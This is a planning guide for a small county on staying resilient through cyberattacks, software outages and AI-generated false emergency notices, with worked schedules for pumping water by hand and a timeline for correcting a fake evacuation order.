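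Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees. When an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped, the city took the plant offline, asked residents to use less water, and drew on its storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* reports that a week later they were still running the plant by hand, disconnected from the internet. Larger Minnesota cities, including Plymouth, also used manual procedures to keep water running, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

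Stored water and people who knew the pumps shortened Braham's outage, and neither depends on a computer. The FBI and EPA similarly concluded that, across the whole campaign, the harm to a utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

The FBI and EPA did not mention AI, and the method needed little skill. The attackers turned on password protection themselves, which suggests that some controllers had none. U.S. intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), but public evidence doesn't establish that one group was responsible for all the attacks.

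Three weeks later, AI did appear in a warning about a different brand of controller. NSA (2026) said that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in several sectors, including water. That activity was mainly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. The warning is a good reason to expect AI in the next campaign, but not to assume that attackers used it in July's.

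Alpena Township, Michigan, has about 9,100 residents, nearly the same as the invented county. Attackers hit a vendor's cloud platform that the township's contractor used to monitor wells, pumps and sewer stations, and the contractor had to reprogram controllers at several sites to reconnect them. Water and sewer service continued, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026), probably because the township used the network mainly for monitoring. Other customers of the vendor had treatment plants that depended on the platform, and they were affected more severely.

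The vendor quoted $14,495 for 15 more secure modems, or about $970 each. In late August the township's trustees postponed the decision so they could gather information (The Alpena News, *Alpena Township board tables SCADA upgrade after July cyberattack*, 2026). The FBI heard about the delay and visited the township. The trustees then approved the quote unanimously, nine weeks after the attack (The Alpena News, *Alpena Township approves $14,495 water SCADA upgrade*, 2026). Algonac, another Michigan community, contained a similar attack and approved an $8,850 upgrade (Topping, *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems*, 2026). For the invented county, $14,495 would be 0.12% of the general fund. The spending limits that the commissioners approve with the annex should be high enough to cover a purchase of that size.

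In September 2024, Arkansas City, Kansas, a city of about 12,000, found a cybersecurity problem at its water treatment plant and switched to manual operation as a precaution, without interrupting service. No public evidence indicates that AI was involved.

### Attacks on government offices

Offices have recovered much more slowly than pumps. Attackers used ransomware in three of these four cases, and in the fourth they forced St. Paul to shut down its systems to limit the damage.

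- **Texas, August 2019.** Attackers locked the files of more than 20 local governments in one morning, 23 by the state's first count. They got in through a company that managed computers for several of them. State teams had cleared every site to begin rebuilding within a week, and more than half were operating normally by early September. The attackers wanted $2.5 million, and the state knew of nobody who paid. The attack predates today's AI tools.
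- **Cleveland Municipal Court, early 2025.** The court closed for a week and needed more than three weeks to return to normal operations, according to Heaton. Reports suggest that the ransomware group, Qilin, uses AI heavily, but that doesn't show it used AI on the court.
- **St. Paul, Minnesota, July 2025.** Some services were offline for more than a month, and public internet at city buildings came back after almost eight weeks, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response* (2025). Staff checked the devices and reset the passwords of 3,500 employees over three days, as CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online* describes. Nobody has established a role for AI.
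- **Lancaster, Ohio, August 2026.** The city took its computers offline on August 6 and had not fully recovered 22 days later, according to Topping (2026), in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*. Card payments were among the services delayed. AI's role is unknown.

In St. Paul 911 kept working, and in Lancaster the attack did not directly affect 911, water, wastewater or phones. The cities may have kept these services on separate networks, which would be worth copying. The other systems took weeks to restore. The invented county's worksheet assumes that the payroll system would be back in 15 days, but Lancaster's experience suggests at least 22. The clerk should change the figure to 22, which raises the payroll shortfall from 12 days to 19.

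### Writing the continuity plan

The annex already lists the county's essential functions. The county can turn that list into a continuity plan by adding, for each function, one page of instructions that a tired person could follow at 3 a.m. without a computer.

1. **Copy the functions and their tolerable interruptions from the worksheet.** Add payment of water bills, because the CUSI incident shows that it can fail on its own.
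2. **Write the fallback.** The page names who does it, where the key and the manual are, and what to check while the usual system is down. For payroll, the clerk gets the bank's written agreement in advance to repeat last month's payments. Some employees will then get the wrong overtime, and the clerk corrects it afterward.
3. **Print the contacts.** The list has home and cell numbers for staff, vendors' support lines with account numbers, the state's emergency duty officer, the insurer, and the nearest FBI field office. It also has the 24-hour line of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 1-844-729-2472. Copies go in the emergency manager's car, the pump house and the clerk's home. During an email outage, staff fall back on phone calls and, if those fail, a fixed meeting place and time.
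4. **Make backups that the county can restore.** One copy stays disconnected from the network so that ransomware can't reach it. Twice a year the clerk restores one real file and opens it.
5. **Work out how long a full restore takes.** Over an internet connection, the hours needed are about 2.2 × gigabytes ÷ megabits per second. A county with 500 gigabytes of records and a 50-megabit line would wait 22 hours, or longer if anyone else is using the line. A local disk would be much faster.
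6. **Check what the backup contains.** At least one victim of the July attacks found altered programs in its controllers, and the FBI and EPA advise utilities to verify that a backup is clean before loading it.
7. **Change the vendor terms at the next renewal.** The county asks for notice of any security incident within 24 hours, a monthly export of its own data in a format it can open, and warning before major updates. A promise of 99.5% uptime still allows 44 hours of downtime a year, and all 44 could come at once. That is three times what the town's tank can cover.
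8. **Decide in advance how to patch.** CISA publishes a free list of flaws that attackers are already using. Patches for those, on anything connected to the internet, come first. Staff try each patch on one computer before the rest, and never on payroll software in the week before payday. Nobody updates the pump software until the operator is on site and ready to run the pumps by hand.
9. **Agree on the order of calls.** The vendor comes first, from the printed number. The state duty officer comes next, then the insurer, since a policy may not pay for help that the county hires without asking. The FBI and CISA follow.

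Step 7 is the hardest for a small customer because a vendor with thousands of clients is unlikely to rewrite its contract for one county. The county should ask for changes jointly with neighbors that use the same product. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) similarly advises utilities to contact their installers and service providers proactively, because attackers can exploit the same setup at every customer.

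The plan will leave out some failures. Losing the means to warn residents belongs in the same category as false information, since both leave people unsure what to believe.

### A worked fallback for the town's water

The example assumes that the town system serves 4,000 people who each use 100 gallons a day, for a total of 400,000 gallons a day, or about 16,700 an hour. The full tank holds a 14-hour supply, about 233,000 gallons. The one pump delivers 500 gallons a minute, or 30,000 an hour. A real operator would replace these assumed figures with readings.

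Running the pump by hand doesn't mean running it all day:

pumping hours per day = daily use ÷ hourly pump output = 400,000 ÷ 30,000 = 13.3

The tank supplies water for the rest of the day while the crew sleeps. The worksheet is designed for a 48-hour software outage, and the schedule below keeps a four-hour supply of water in the tank for fires.

| Hours since the failure | What happens | Water left in the tank |
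| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | No pump readings arrive, which sets off the trigger | Falls from 14 hours to 12 |
| 2 to 6 | The crew reaches the pump house and switches the pump to manual | Falls to 8 |
| 6 to 13.5 | The pump runs until the tank is full | Rises to 14 |
| 13.5 to 23.5 | Pump off, crew rests | Falls to 4 |
| 23.5 to 36 | The pump runs | Rises to 14 |
| 36 to 46 | Pump off, crew rests | Falls to 4 |
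| 46 to 48 | The pump runs until the software returns | Rises to between 5 and 6 |

The pump runs for 22 hours in all. Each shift needs an operator and a helper from the road crew, who reads the tank gauge and tests the chlorine. The operator has to stay with the pump because manual mode may bypass the automatic shutoffs that prevent an overflow or a pump running dry. Two people for 22 hours is 44 staff hours, or $1,760.

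The town's only operator could barely manage this schedule alone, with ten-hour rests. The 12.5-hour run on the second day would be exhausting, and a third day would be unsafe. Two operators could split the long run into shifts of about six hours and continue for perhaps three weeks before missed maintenance became the bigger problem. Three weeks would cost about $22,400 in staff time, most of it for people the county already employs. If residents cut their water use by a quarter, the pump would run only ten hours a day.

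The tank is rarely full when the software fails. At two-thirds full it holds a little over nine hours of water, and the six hours allowed for the trigger and the switch would leave only about three, less than the fire reserve. If the last reading was below two-thirds, the operator should go straight to the pump house instead of waiting two hours. The schedule also assumes electricity. If an ice storm cuts the power, pumping will require a generator, which the plan covers on a different page.

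A drill takes two people about three hours. They disconnect the controller's modem, switch the pump to manual, run it for an hour, read the gauge by eye, test the chlorine, and put everything back. They record how long the switch took because the four-hour limit depends on it. Bringing the second operator to both of the year's drills adds $240 to the $480 already in the county's list of actions and raises the break-even probability for a $60,000 outage from 0.8% to 1.2%.

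### Keeping people who can do the work by hand

The schedule depends on a second operator, whom the town doesn't have. In the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will replace or when, and that guessing can leave too few trained workers. Young people avoid training for jobs that seem doomed, and employers stop offering that training. If the AI then fails or never arrives, nobody can do the work. Price recommends that governments pay for training, record what experienced workers know, and keep essential skills in use.

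In 2020, many states' unemployment systems still depended on COBOL, a programming language that few programmers had learned in decades. When the pandemic put 24 million people out of work, states had to call retired programmers back to keep paying benefits.

The example supports the argument less firmly than it seems to, because the improvised recall worked, which could mean that a standing reserve was unnecessary. But it worked partly because enough of those programmers were still alive and willing, and a state shouldn't plan on that luck. Cost is another objection, since money spent maintaining an old skill could go toward replacing the old system. Price accepts that states could have modernized instead, and for COBOL that may have been the better choice. Modernizing a water pump doesn't remove the need for manual skill, because even the most modern controller needs somebody who can run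 the pump without it.

A county needs only a few people in reserve who can do the work manually, so the cost is low. The hypothetical county could pay a retired operator $600 a year to keep a license current and attend the drills, and ask the previous payroll clerk to spend an afternoon writing notes. Braham had two employees who could run the plant manually. A town that cut one of them because software now did the job would save a salary but lose most of its ability to run the plant if the software failed.

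### Sharing the response with others

Even a well-drilled county will need outside help with ransomware, and private firms may not be available. McMillan reports that during the November outages, cyberattack response specialists were so busy that they were turning customers away. The county should ask its insurer now which firm would come and whether it can sign an agreement with that firm in advance.

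Governments can pool help in several ways. Hardly anyone has measured how well these work, and the table relies more on cases than on studies.

| Form | What it offers | Evidence | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State response team | Specialists who visit, assess the damage and set priorities | The Texas response in 2019 is the best case: every site cleared for rebuilding in a week | No comparison with similar towns that had no state help |
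| National Guard cyber unit | More specialists, at the governor's order | St. Paul had the Guard's help in 2025, and some services still took weeks to return | Small towns may not qualify |
| Mutual aid between utilities | Operators, pumps and generators from neighbors | Long use after storms; little record in cyberattacks | Neighbors may have the same failure at the same time |
| Volunteer cyber corps | Screened professionals who help for little or no money | Michigan and Ohio have them, but published results are few | Volunteers have jobs and may need the state's permission to deploy |
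| University clinic | Students under supervision who review a town's security, usually free | Clinics can count the clients they serve, which doesn't show how many attacks they prevented | Suited to prevention, and tied to the academic year |

Other states could copy what worked in Texas. One state agency led the response, so small towns didn't have to compete for attention, and the teams assessed all the sites before choosing which to rebuild first. State coordination also helped Braham, on a smaller scale, in 2026. The city would have kept looking for a broken pump if it hadn't learned from talking to Minnesota's IT staff that other cities had the same problem.

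Mutual aid is the most natural fit for a small water system, because an operator from the next town already knows how pumps work. But neighboring systems can be attacked at the same time. In July, attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota systems in two days, and a town that asked another for help might have found that the other had no operator to spare. The invented county should sign an agreement with one neighbor and with one utility a few hours away that uses a different vendor. The distant operator would arrive too late for the first pumping run at hour 6 but in time for the long one at hour 23.5.

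A volunteer corps or a university clinic is more useful before an attack. A clinic could spend a semester checking passwords, finding controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, and testing whether backups restore. Alpena Township is seeking a free review of this kind through the federal cybersecurity grant program, whose future is uncertain. If no clinic is nearby, the county can apply on the EPA's website for the agency's technical assistance on cybersecurity for water systems.

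## Planning for false information and lost communication

The invented county ranked a false evacuation or drinking-water notice second among its risks, behind a failure of the town's water. On its worksheet, the county allowed one hour to correct such a notice but assumed the correction would take six. A small office could lose most of those hours working out who may speak for the county, whether the danger is real and what the website password is, but it can prepare for all three questions beforehand.

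### Four events that need different responses

AI tools can now fake a message from a local official. News Facts Network (2026), in *Scammers Use AI Clone of Florida Sheriff to Threaten Residents With Arrest*, reports that criminals cloned a sheriff's voice in October 2026 and used it to frighten people with the prospect of jail. *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (Bureau of AI) describes a case closer to the invented county's risk. The forged advisory announced statewide limits on bonfires, trail rides and other large outdoor events in the governor's name, with state seals, a made-up signature and a QR code. The state's public safety department replied that the document had no legal authority and told people not to scan the code. Nobody has published a count of the people who believed either fake, so these cases are stronger evidence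 that official messages are easy to forge than that the forgeries deceive people.

A false report can also draw emergency crews away from real calls. On October 8, 2025, a woman in Montgomery County, Maryland, texted her husband a picture of a strange man on their couch. He thought it was real and called 911, TechSpot reports. Eight police cruisers went to the house, where officers learned that the picture was an AI-generated prank, and police charged the woman with making false statements (NewsNation's *Woman charged after using AI image in false police report*). A week later, Fountain, Colorado, sent ten officers and several detectives to a similar prank, according to Particle News' *Fountain police mobilize after AI homeless man prank triggers false burglary call*. A response that size would probably take every deputy on duty in the invented county. The husband believed what he reported,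 so a dispatcher could not have caught the prank by listening for signs of lying.

During a real disaster, the problem is the number of false claims. After Hurricane Helene struck in late September 2024, rumors spread that FEMA was seizing land and that survivors could get only $750. In mid-October, FEMA briefly stopped door-to-door visits in parts of western North Carolina after reports of an armed threat to its workers. Rumors and harassment have forced federal agencies to halt field operations and left disaster victims without aid, according to *Life-saving disaster relief sabotaged by right-wing trolls* (Bittle, 2026). People invented most of Helene's damaging rumors without AI, but AI adds convincing pictures. At the height of the flooding in Kent, Washington, in December 2025, AI-generated videos showed catastrophic flash floods that had not happened (FOX 13 Seattle, *AI videos, conspiracy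 claims muddy reality after South King County flooding*). In November 2026, officials in Fannin County, Georgia, said AI-made falsehoods were complicating their flood recovery (The Atlanta Focal, *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery*, 2026).

Finally, a county can lose its alert system. A ransomware group says it broke into the company behind CodeRED, an alert service used by many local governments, on November 1, 2025, and encrypted its files on November 10. No public evidence links AI to the attack. Local governments in 15 states issued notices to residents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. Weld County, Colorado, could send alerts again on December 16, more than five weeks after the encryption (Weld County's *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system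 for residents* (2025)). St. Mary's County, Maryland, approved a replacement from another company on January 6, 2026 (Conduit Street's *Cybersecurity Incident Prompts Emergency Alert System Transition in St. Mary’s County* (2026)). The restored CodeRED used a March 31, 2025 backup, so some people who had signed up after that date were probably missing from the list.

| Event | What to find out first | First action |
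| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated message from an official | Did the county send it, and is the danger real anyway? | Post the true situation and what residents should do |
| False report that draws crews | Has anyone spoken to the person in danger? | Send a crew, and keep calling that person while it drives |
| Flood of false claims | Which claims could get someone hurt or keep them from applying for aid? | Answer those on one page and leave the rest alone |
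| Loss of the alert system | Which channels still work? | Ask the backup sender to stand by, and tell residents where to listen |

### What a good warning contains

Researchers who study warnings broadly agree that a message needs to include who is sending it, what the hazard is, where it is, when to act, and what to do. The federal alert system uses a similar format that also includes when the threat should end or when to expect news (Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026)).

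The five parts of a warning matter because most people look for confirmation before they act. They call a neighbor, check their phone or look out of the window. If the warning leaves out the place or the time, they look for that too, often on the same social media where the rumors are.

Many real alerts fail this test. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives a made-up example of an alert about a train leaking ammonia. The alert locates the danger by a railroad milepost and two lettered sectors, and orders everyone to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". SIP stands for "shelter in place", which residents might have to look up. The writer could have said "go indoors and close the windows" instead. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), by Sutton, Vos and colleagues, offers free help with wording warning messages. Preppr, a company that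 sells AI tools to emergency managers, builds on it.

According to the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), cell phone alerts are also limited to 360 characters, and carriers must send older networks a version of at most 90. The FCC has proposed dropping the shorter version. Carriers also differ in how often they repeat an alert. In 2021 tests, AT&T repeated it every minute and Verizon repeated it once, a minute after the first. Someone who drives into the area ten minutes later may not get the alert, which is a good reason to put a deputy on the road as well.

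The message should name the area it applies to, even though the system is supposed to target phones by location. In August 2026, an evacuation alert for a wildfire in Summit County, Utah, reached phones outside the evacuation area and confused people across northern Utah (KSL's *Summit County Sheriff's Office explains faulty wildfire evacuation alert*).

A well-worded alert doesn't help people who never receive it. Paradise, California, had practiced its alerts and run evacuation simulations, and its county had both CodeRED and permission to use the federal system. The warnings still failed, according to Harvard's Ash Center (2026), when a fire destroyed the town in November 2018 and killed 85 people.

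### Whether denials spread rumors

Jason Davis, who studies disinformation at Syracuse University, explains in CBS News' *As L.A. fires burn, officials work to counter false rumors and misinformation* that officials used to ignore rumors because they thought answering one gave it credibility, but that this has changed. During the January 2025 fires, the Los Angeles Fire Department publicly denied a claim that it was asking ordinary people to come and fight them.

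People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard several times. An early experiment also suggested that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, but later research mostly did not support that finding. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened the false belief. Corrections usually reduce a false belief without removing it completely.

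But the people in those experiments had all seen the claim before they saw the correction. Most of the claims were about politics, and nobody was deciding whether to evacuate. A county's post might introduce a rumor to thousands of people who had never heard it. It is sensible to answer a rumor only if it could hurt someone or if two residents have independently reported it.

*The Debunking Handbook* (2020), a guide by misinformation researchers, recommends starting with the fact, mentioning the falsehood once, explaining why it is wrong and ending with the fact. Bellaire, Texas, did roughly this in November 2025, when a fire alarm over a freon leak had emptied the high school and an AI-generated picture of flames on the roof was spreading. The city's post began "There is no fire at Bellaire High School" and then mentioned the fake, according to PetaPixel's *AI Photo of a Fire Sparks Panic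 at High School* (2025).

The speed of a correction matters at least as much as its wording. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert.

Inyo County, California, provides a useful model for correcting a mistaken alert during a real emergency. On July 24, 2026, a technical error sent out a countywide evacuation order while lightning fires were burning. Sierra Wave's *Inyo County Accidentally Issued County Wide Evacuation Orders* (2026) includes the notice in which the county admits the mistake, lists the warnings and orders still in force, and gives a phone number and the official website. The county also promises that the Big Pine fire station will sound its alarm three times, a signal nobody can fake on social media,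 if the warning there becomes an order.

The notice's weakness is that it opens with the mistaken order and an apology, before giving the real order for Big Pine Canyon. A camper in the canyon who read only the first two sentences might have decided to stay. If some people still have to leave, the correction should tell them so first.

A denial may also not be enough. CISA (2023), the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote a fictional scenario in which fake videos of a radiation leak send people fleeing Denver. Several agencies find no radiation, but residents demand proof that the videos are fake. A small county usually can't prove that a video is fake, but it can often show what actually happened. If a fake video shows a dam failing, for example, the county can publish a photograph of a deputy standing on the intact dam.

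### Alerts written by AI

Chatbots can turn jargon into plain English, which makes them very tempting to use. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency management agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but experts think its use is already common. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect chatbot-generated graphic of where a jet of high winds might strike. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the tool "did what he wanted it to do", which was to get people to focus on the risk in that county.

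AI-written wording did better in a test than that graphic did in practice. In a University of Texas study described by Texas Connect (2025), AI-written emergency messages made people more concerned than human-written ones did, and people often found the AI-written messages more credible. The human-written messages made people feel safer, which the researchers considered a drawback because people who feel safe may not prepare.

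These results support using AI for a preparedness campaign more than for an evacuation order, because the study measured feelings, and a concerned reader may still stay home. If people find AI-written text more believable, they will also find it more believable when it is wrong or comes from a scammer.

Residents also receive AI summaries that no official has seen. On January 30, 2026, an app that uses AI to follow dispatch radio mistook a training exercise for a real fire and told people near Frederick, Colorado, that firefighters were fighting a commercial fire downtown, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 29, 2025, the chatbot on the social media site X wrongly told users that the alerts were over. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency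 communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) discusses this error along with fake videos of giant waves.

The hypothetical county can safely use AI to draft messages months ahead, when someone has time to correct them. On the night of an emergency, one person fills in the road, the time and the instruction, and a second person reads the message aloud before it goes out. The county should also announce its pump drills beforehand, because an app may overhear them and report a real emergency.

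### Who can send an alert

Emergency alerts to every phone in an area go through FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which can send the same message to radio, television and weather radio at once. The system is free to use, but a local government has to apply to FEMA for permission and buy approved software. In 2020, about 70% of the population lived in a place with a local authority that could send these alerts. Elsewhere, local officials have to ask the state to send alerts, which takes longer. Some counties don't have their own access because of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Alert System*.

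Many counties instead use commercial services that text or call people who have signed up. These services are easier to customize, but many residents never sign up.

The CodeRED attack left some counties without local alerts or access to the federal alert system, because they used one product for both. Stanton County, Nebraska, had CodeRED free through the state. When the service went down, FEMA also suspended the county's certificate for the federal system, because it was tied to the CodeRED software. The county couldn't send evacuation notices to phones and relied on sirens, local media, websites and notices from the sheriff and fire crews, according to Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025). National Weather Service alerts still worked. Beltrami County, Minnesota, lost its access in the same way, but the state agreed to send phone alerts on request,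 with some delay, according to Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025).

Sharing a vendor is as risky for emergency alerts as it is for water software, so a county that relies on its neighbor should check which alert service the neighbor uses. During the CodeRED outage, Weld County could get help from neighboring Larimer County (Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1*).

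Radio can also carry fake alerts. Attackers have repeatedly taken over poorly secured equipment at radio stations and broadcast alert tones with an offensive song, and the attacks continued into 2026. In June the FCC ordered stations to replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and put the equipment behind a firewall. It has also proposed that stations authenticate every alert before they broadcast it. The emergency manager can ask the local station whether it has taken the three required steps.

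### A procedure for a small office

The hypothetical county relies on text alerts that people must sign up for, and it is not authorized to send federal alerts. Five preparations would meet most of its needs.

1. Choose one official page and make everything else point to it. The top line always gives the current status and the time of the last change, even when the status is "no emergency". Two people have the password, and the phone line plays the same message for residents without internet access.
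2. Write the messages now. The county needs a real evacuation order, a drinking-water notice, a correction of a fake and a notice that the text alerts are down. Each leaves blanks for the place, time and road. Officials in Hagerty's account of Alert SouthBay, a program that covers 15 cities near Los Angeles, drafted sample alerts in the days before a tropical storm in August 2023.
3. Call back before acting on an unusual request. The county already does this for changes to bank details. Wharton (2026), in *How Special Districts Can Spot AI Deepfake Scams*, imagines a video call in which a fake manager asks for an urgent wire transfer. A cloned sheriff could just as easily phone the dispatcher and demand an evacuation order, and the county would then send the false alert itself. The dispatcher hangs up and reaches the sheriff by radio or on the printed number, which takes about a minute.
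4. Agree on a backup sender. The emergency manager asks the state duty officer what the state needs before it will send a phone alert for the county, then times a practice request. FEMA runs a test lab where authorized senders can practice without alerting anyone. The county also agrees on a siren pattern with the fire chief and publishes it.
5. List the people residents already believe. In one town, a siren blared for more than 40 minutes by mistake. A resident who feared drowning heard from a passing driver that Facebook called it a false alarm, and wasn't sure whether to trust him until a sheriff came by and confirmed it, according to Nautilus. The county's list might have a dozen names, such as the fire chief, the school principal, two pastors and the manager of the nursing home.

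Contacts on the list can also alert the local government to false information. In Columbia, Missouri, the mayor learned of an AI-altered video from a resident and thanked them publicly (Hauswirth, in *Columbia Mayor Buffaloe informing residents about AI-generated video*).

Writing the messages would take about 4 hours, the agreement with the state 3 hours, the list 2 hours, and a one-hour drill with five people 5 hours. These 14 hours would cost $560.

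A rumor page is worth adding only during a disaster. During hurricanes Helene and Milton, the Red Cross used a chatbot called Clara to give people accurate information about shelters and financial help (Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*). A county of 9,000 can share the same kind of information through ten questions and answers that the clerk updates twice a day.

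### When officials call something fake

The more often officials warn about fakes, the easier it is for someone to dismiss a real recording as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such dismissals in *The Liar's Dividend*, using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal story misinformation gained support when the evidence was text. The tactic mostly failed against video, but people may trust video less as fakes improve.

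Local governments already face this problem. In September 2026, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, said that an embarrassing photograph was an AI-doctored fake (Williams, 2026, *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say*). It appears to be one, but most residents can't check. Columbia's residents could, because the mayor's original video was available for comparison. The invented county should therefore keep and publish complete recordings of its public meetings, and keep its dispatch audio. If the county isn't sure whether a recording is real, it should say so instead of calling the recording fake.

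Officials might also misuse the power to label claims false. This objection is the most serious because small governments have done similar things without AI. For more than a year, officials assured residents of Flint, Michigan, that their tap water was safe, and the state at first disputed the outside researchers who found lead. In Port Huron, also in Michigan, the city manager deleted a resident's critical comments about the pandemic and blocked him. In that case, *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an official's social media activity can count as government action if the official has authority to speak for the government and is using it.

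Some limits would reduce the temptation to misuse the county's corrections page. The county may correct claims about what it has ordered, sent or measured, and about immediate dangers. It may not judge opinions, campaign claims or complaints about officials. Each correction names the evidence and the person who approved it. If the county was wrong, it says so on the same page, just as prominently. Nobody deletes comments for being critical. These rules would not have stopped a determined official in Flint, but they would have required the official to publish the test results behind the claim.

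### The first hour after a fake evacuation order

It is 6:40 on a rainy evening in the invented county, and the National Weather Service has issued a flood watch. A clip in the sheriff's voice appears in a local Facebook group with a forged county notice. In the clip, the voice says that the dam above the town is failing and tells everyone to leave at once by River Road, which floods at a low bridge. One dispatcher is on duty, and the emergency manager is at home.

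| Minute | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The clip and the notice appear |
| 6 | A resident calls dispatch. The dispatcher asks where the caller saw the order and checks the alert log, which shows that the county has sent nothing |
| 9 | A second resident calls, which sets off the trigger. The dispatcher phones the emergency manager and goes back to answering 911 |
| 10 to 13 | The manager calls the dam's operator from the printed list. The operator checks the gauges, which are normal |
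| 14 | The manager posts the prewritten correction on the official page and sends it by text alert |
| 16 | The sheriff confirms that the clip is fake and sends a deputy to the low bridge to turn cars around |
| 19 | The manager calls the radio station. The announcer hangs up, calls the county back on its published number and reads the correction on air at minute 23 |
| 24 | The manager asks the state duty officer to send the correction to phones. The duty officer calls back to check |
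| 28 | The clerk starts calling the people on the trusted list, beginning with the nursing home |
| 30 | The neighboring county's dispatchers take the overflow calls |
| 40 | The state's alert reaches phones |
| 45 | The page adds a photograph of the dam, taken by a firefighter a few minutes earlier |
| 60 | The manager posts the promised update, saves copies of the fake, and reports it to the platform and the FBI |

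The manager calls the dam operator before posting a correction because the dam could be failing even if the evacuation order is fake. In that case, telling people to stay home could kill them. If the operator doesn't answer within three minutes, the manager instead posts that the county has not ordered an evacuation, that it is checking the dam, and that anyone below the dam should get ready to leave by Highway 9.

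With the dam confirmed, the full message reads:

> From the County Sheriff: There is no evacuation order anywhere in the county. The dam is safe. A fake notice is telling people to leave by River Road. Do not drive on River Road, which floods. Stay home. If you have left, return by Highway 9. Next update at 7:40 PM on the county website and local radio.

That message is 304 characters, which fits in a phone alert. The 90-character version is "Sheriff: No evacuation order. Dam is safe. Stay home and keep off River Road."

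The message sends people to the website and the radio because the dispatcher can't talk to everyone. If 5% of the county's 9,000 residents called for two minutes each, the 450 calls would take 15 hours of a dispatcher's time, and a caller with a real emergency could have to wait behind them.

The timetable optimistically assumes that the manager answers the phone, but at 3 a.m. nobody might answer. The dispatcher therefore needs written permission to call the dam and post the correction alone, and the neighboring county would have to take the overflow calls from minute 9.

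On this schedule, the first correction goes out 14 minutes after the fake and reaches most phones after 40. Both times are within the one hour allowed on the county's worksheet, so the five-hour shortfall would disappear. But an untested fallback counts as no fallback on the worksheet, so the shortfall stays at five hours until the county has run the drill and met these times.

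## Turning the plan into assigned, tested and updated actions

Nobody will run the county's false-notice drill unless it is part of their job. Hazard plans often fail to assign such work. They usually have clear goals but few specific policies, and staff can't tell from a goal such as "strengthen the water system against technology failures" what they are supposed to do.

### From an intention to an action

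The Southern Climate Impacts Planning Program's guide lists seven things a hazard plan must state for each action: the action itself, the hazard, the places that face it, who is responsible, a timeline, a rough cost and the funding source. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Handbook* (2025) is stricter about some of them. The responsible party has to be a particular agency, department or position, not the jurisdiction as a whole. The funding source has to be more specific than "federal" or "local", and a plan that uses "short-term" has to define the term.

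An entry can meet all these rules and still be weak. The guide's sample entry proposes ten outdoor warning devices at $30,000 each. It makes the county's emergency manager, the towns' emergency managers and the school superintendents responsible, allows 12 to 24 months, and names five possible funding sources. If none had been installed three years later, it would be hard to say who should have acted. The project might not count as late, because FEMA counts the timeframe from when the work starts, and nobody has to commit to a start date.

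The AI annex doesn't go to FEMA, so the county can set its own rules. Each action gets one owner, a calendar deadline, a trigger, and some proof that it happened.

| Part | Vague version | Rewritten version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Strengthen the water system | Run the town's pump by hand for an hour, twice a year |
| Owner | The county | Water operator |
| Cost | To be determined | 12 staff hours ($480) and $600 a year for a retired operator |
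| Deadline | Ongoing | July 31, 2027, and January 31, 2028 |
| Trigger | None | No pump readings for 2 hours; the operator starts the pump by hand within 4 |
| Funding source | Grants, as available | Water fund |
| Proof | None | A dated log showing how many minutes the switch took |

Including $600 for the retired operator, the drills cost $1,080 a year, so they pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a $60,000 outage is above 1.8%.

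The owner should write the entry with the emergency manager, because an owner who has estimated the hours has at least thought about doing the work. If the owner can't estimate the hours, the action is probably too big. FEMA suggests splitting long projects into phases. For example, "Replace the pump controller's modem" could become a request for a quote by September 1, a vote in October and an installation date once the vendor offers one.

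### Whether governments carry out their plans

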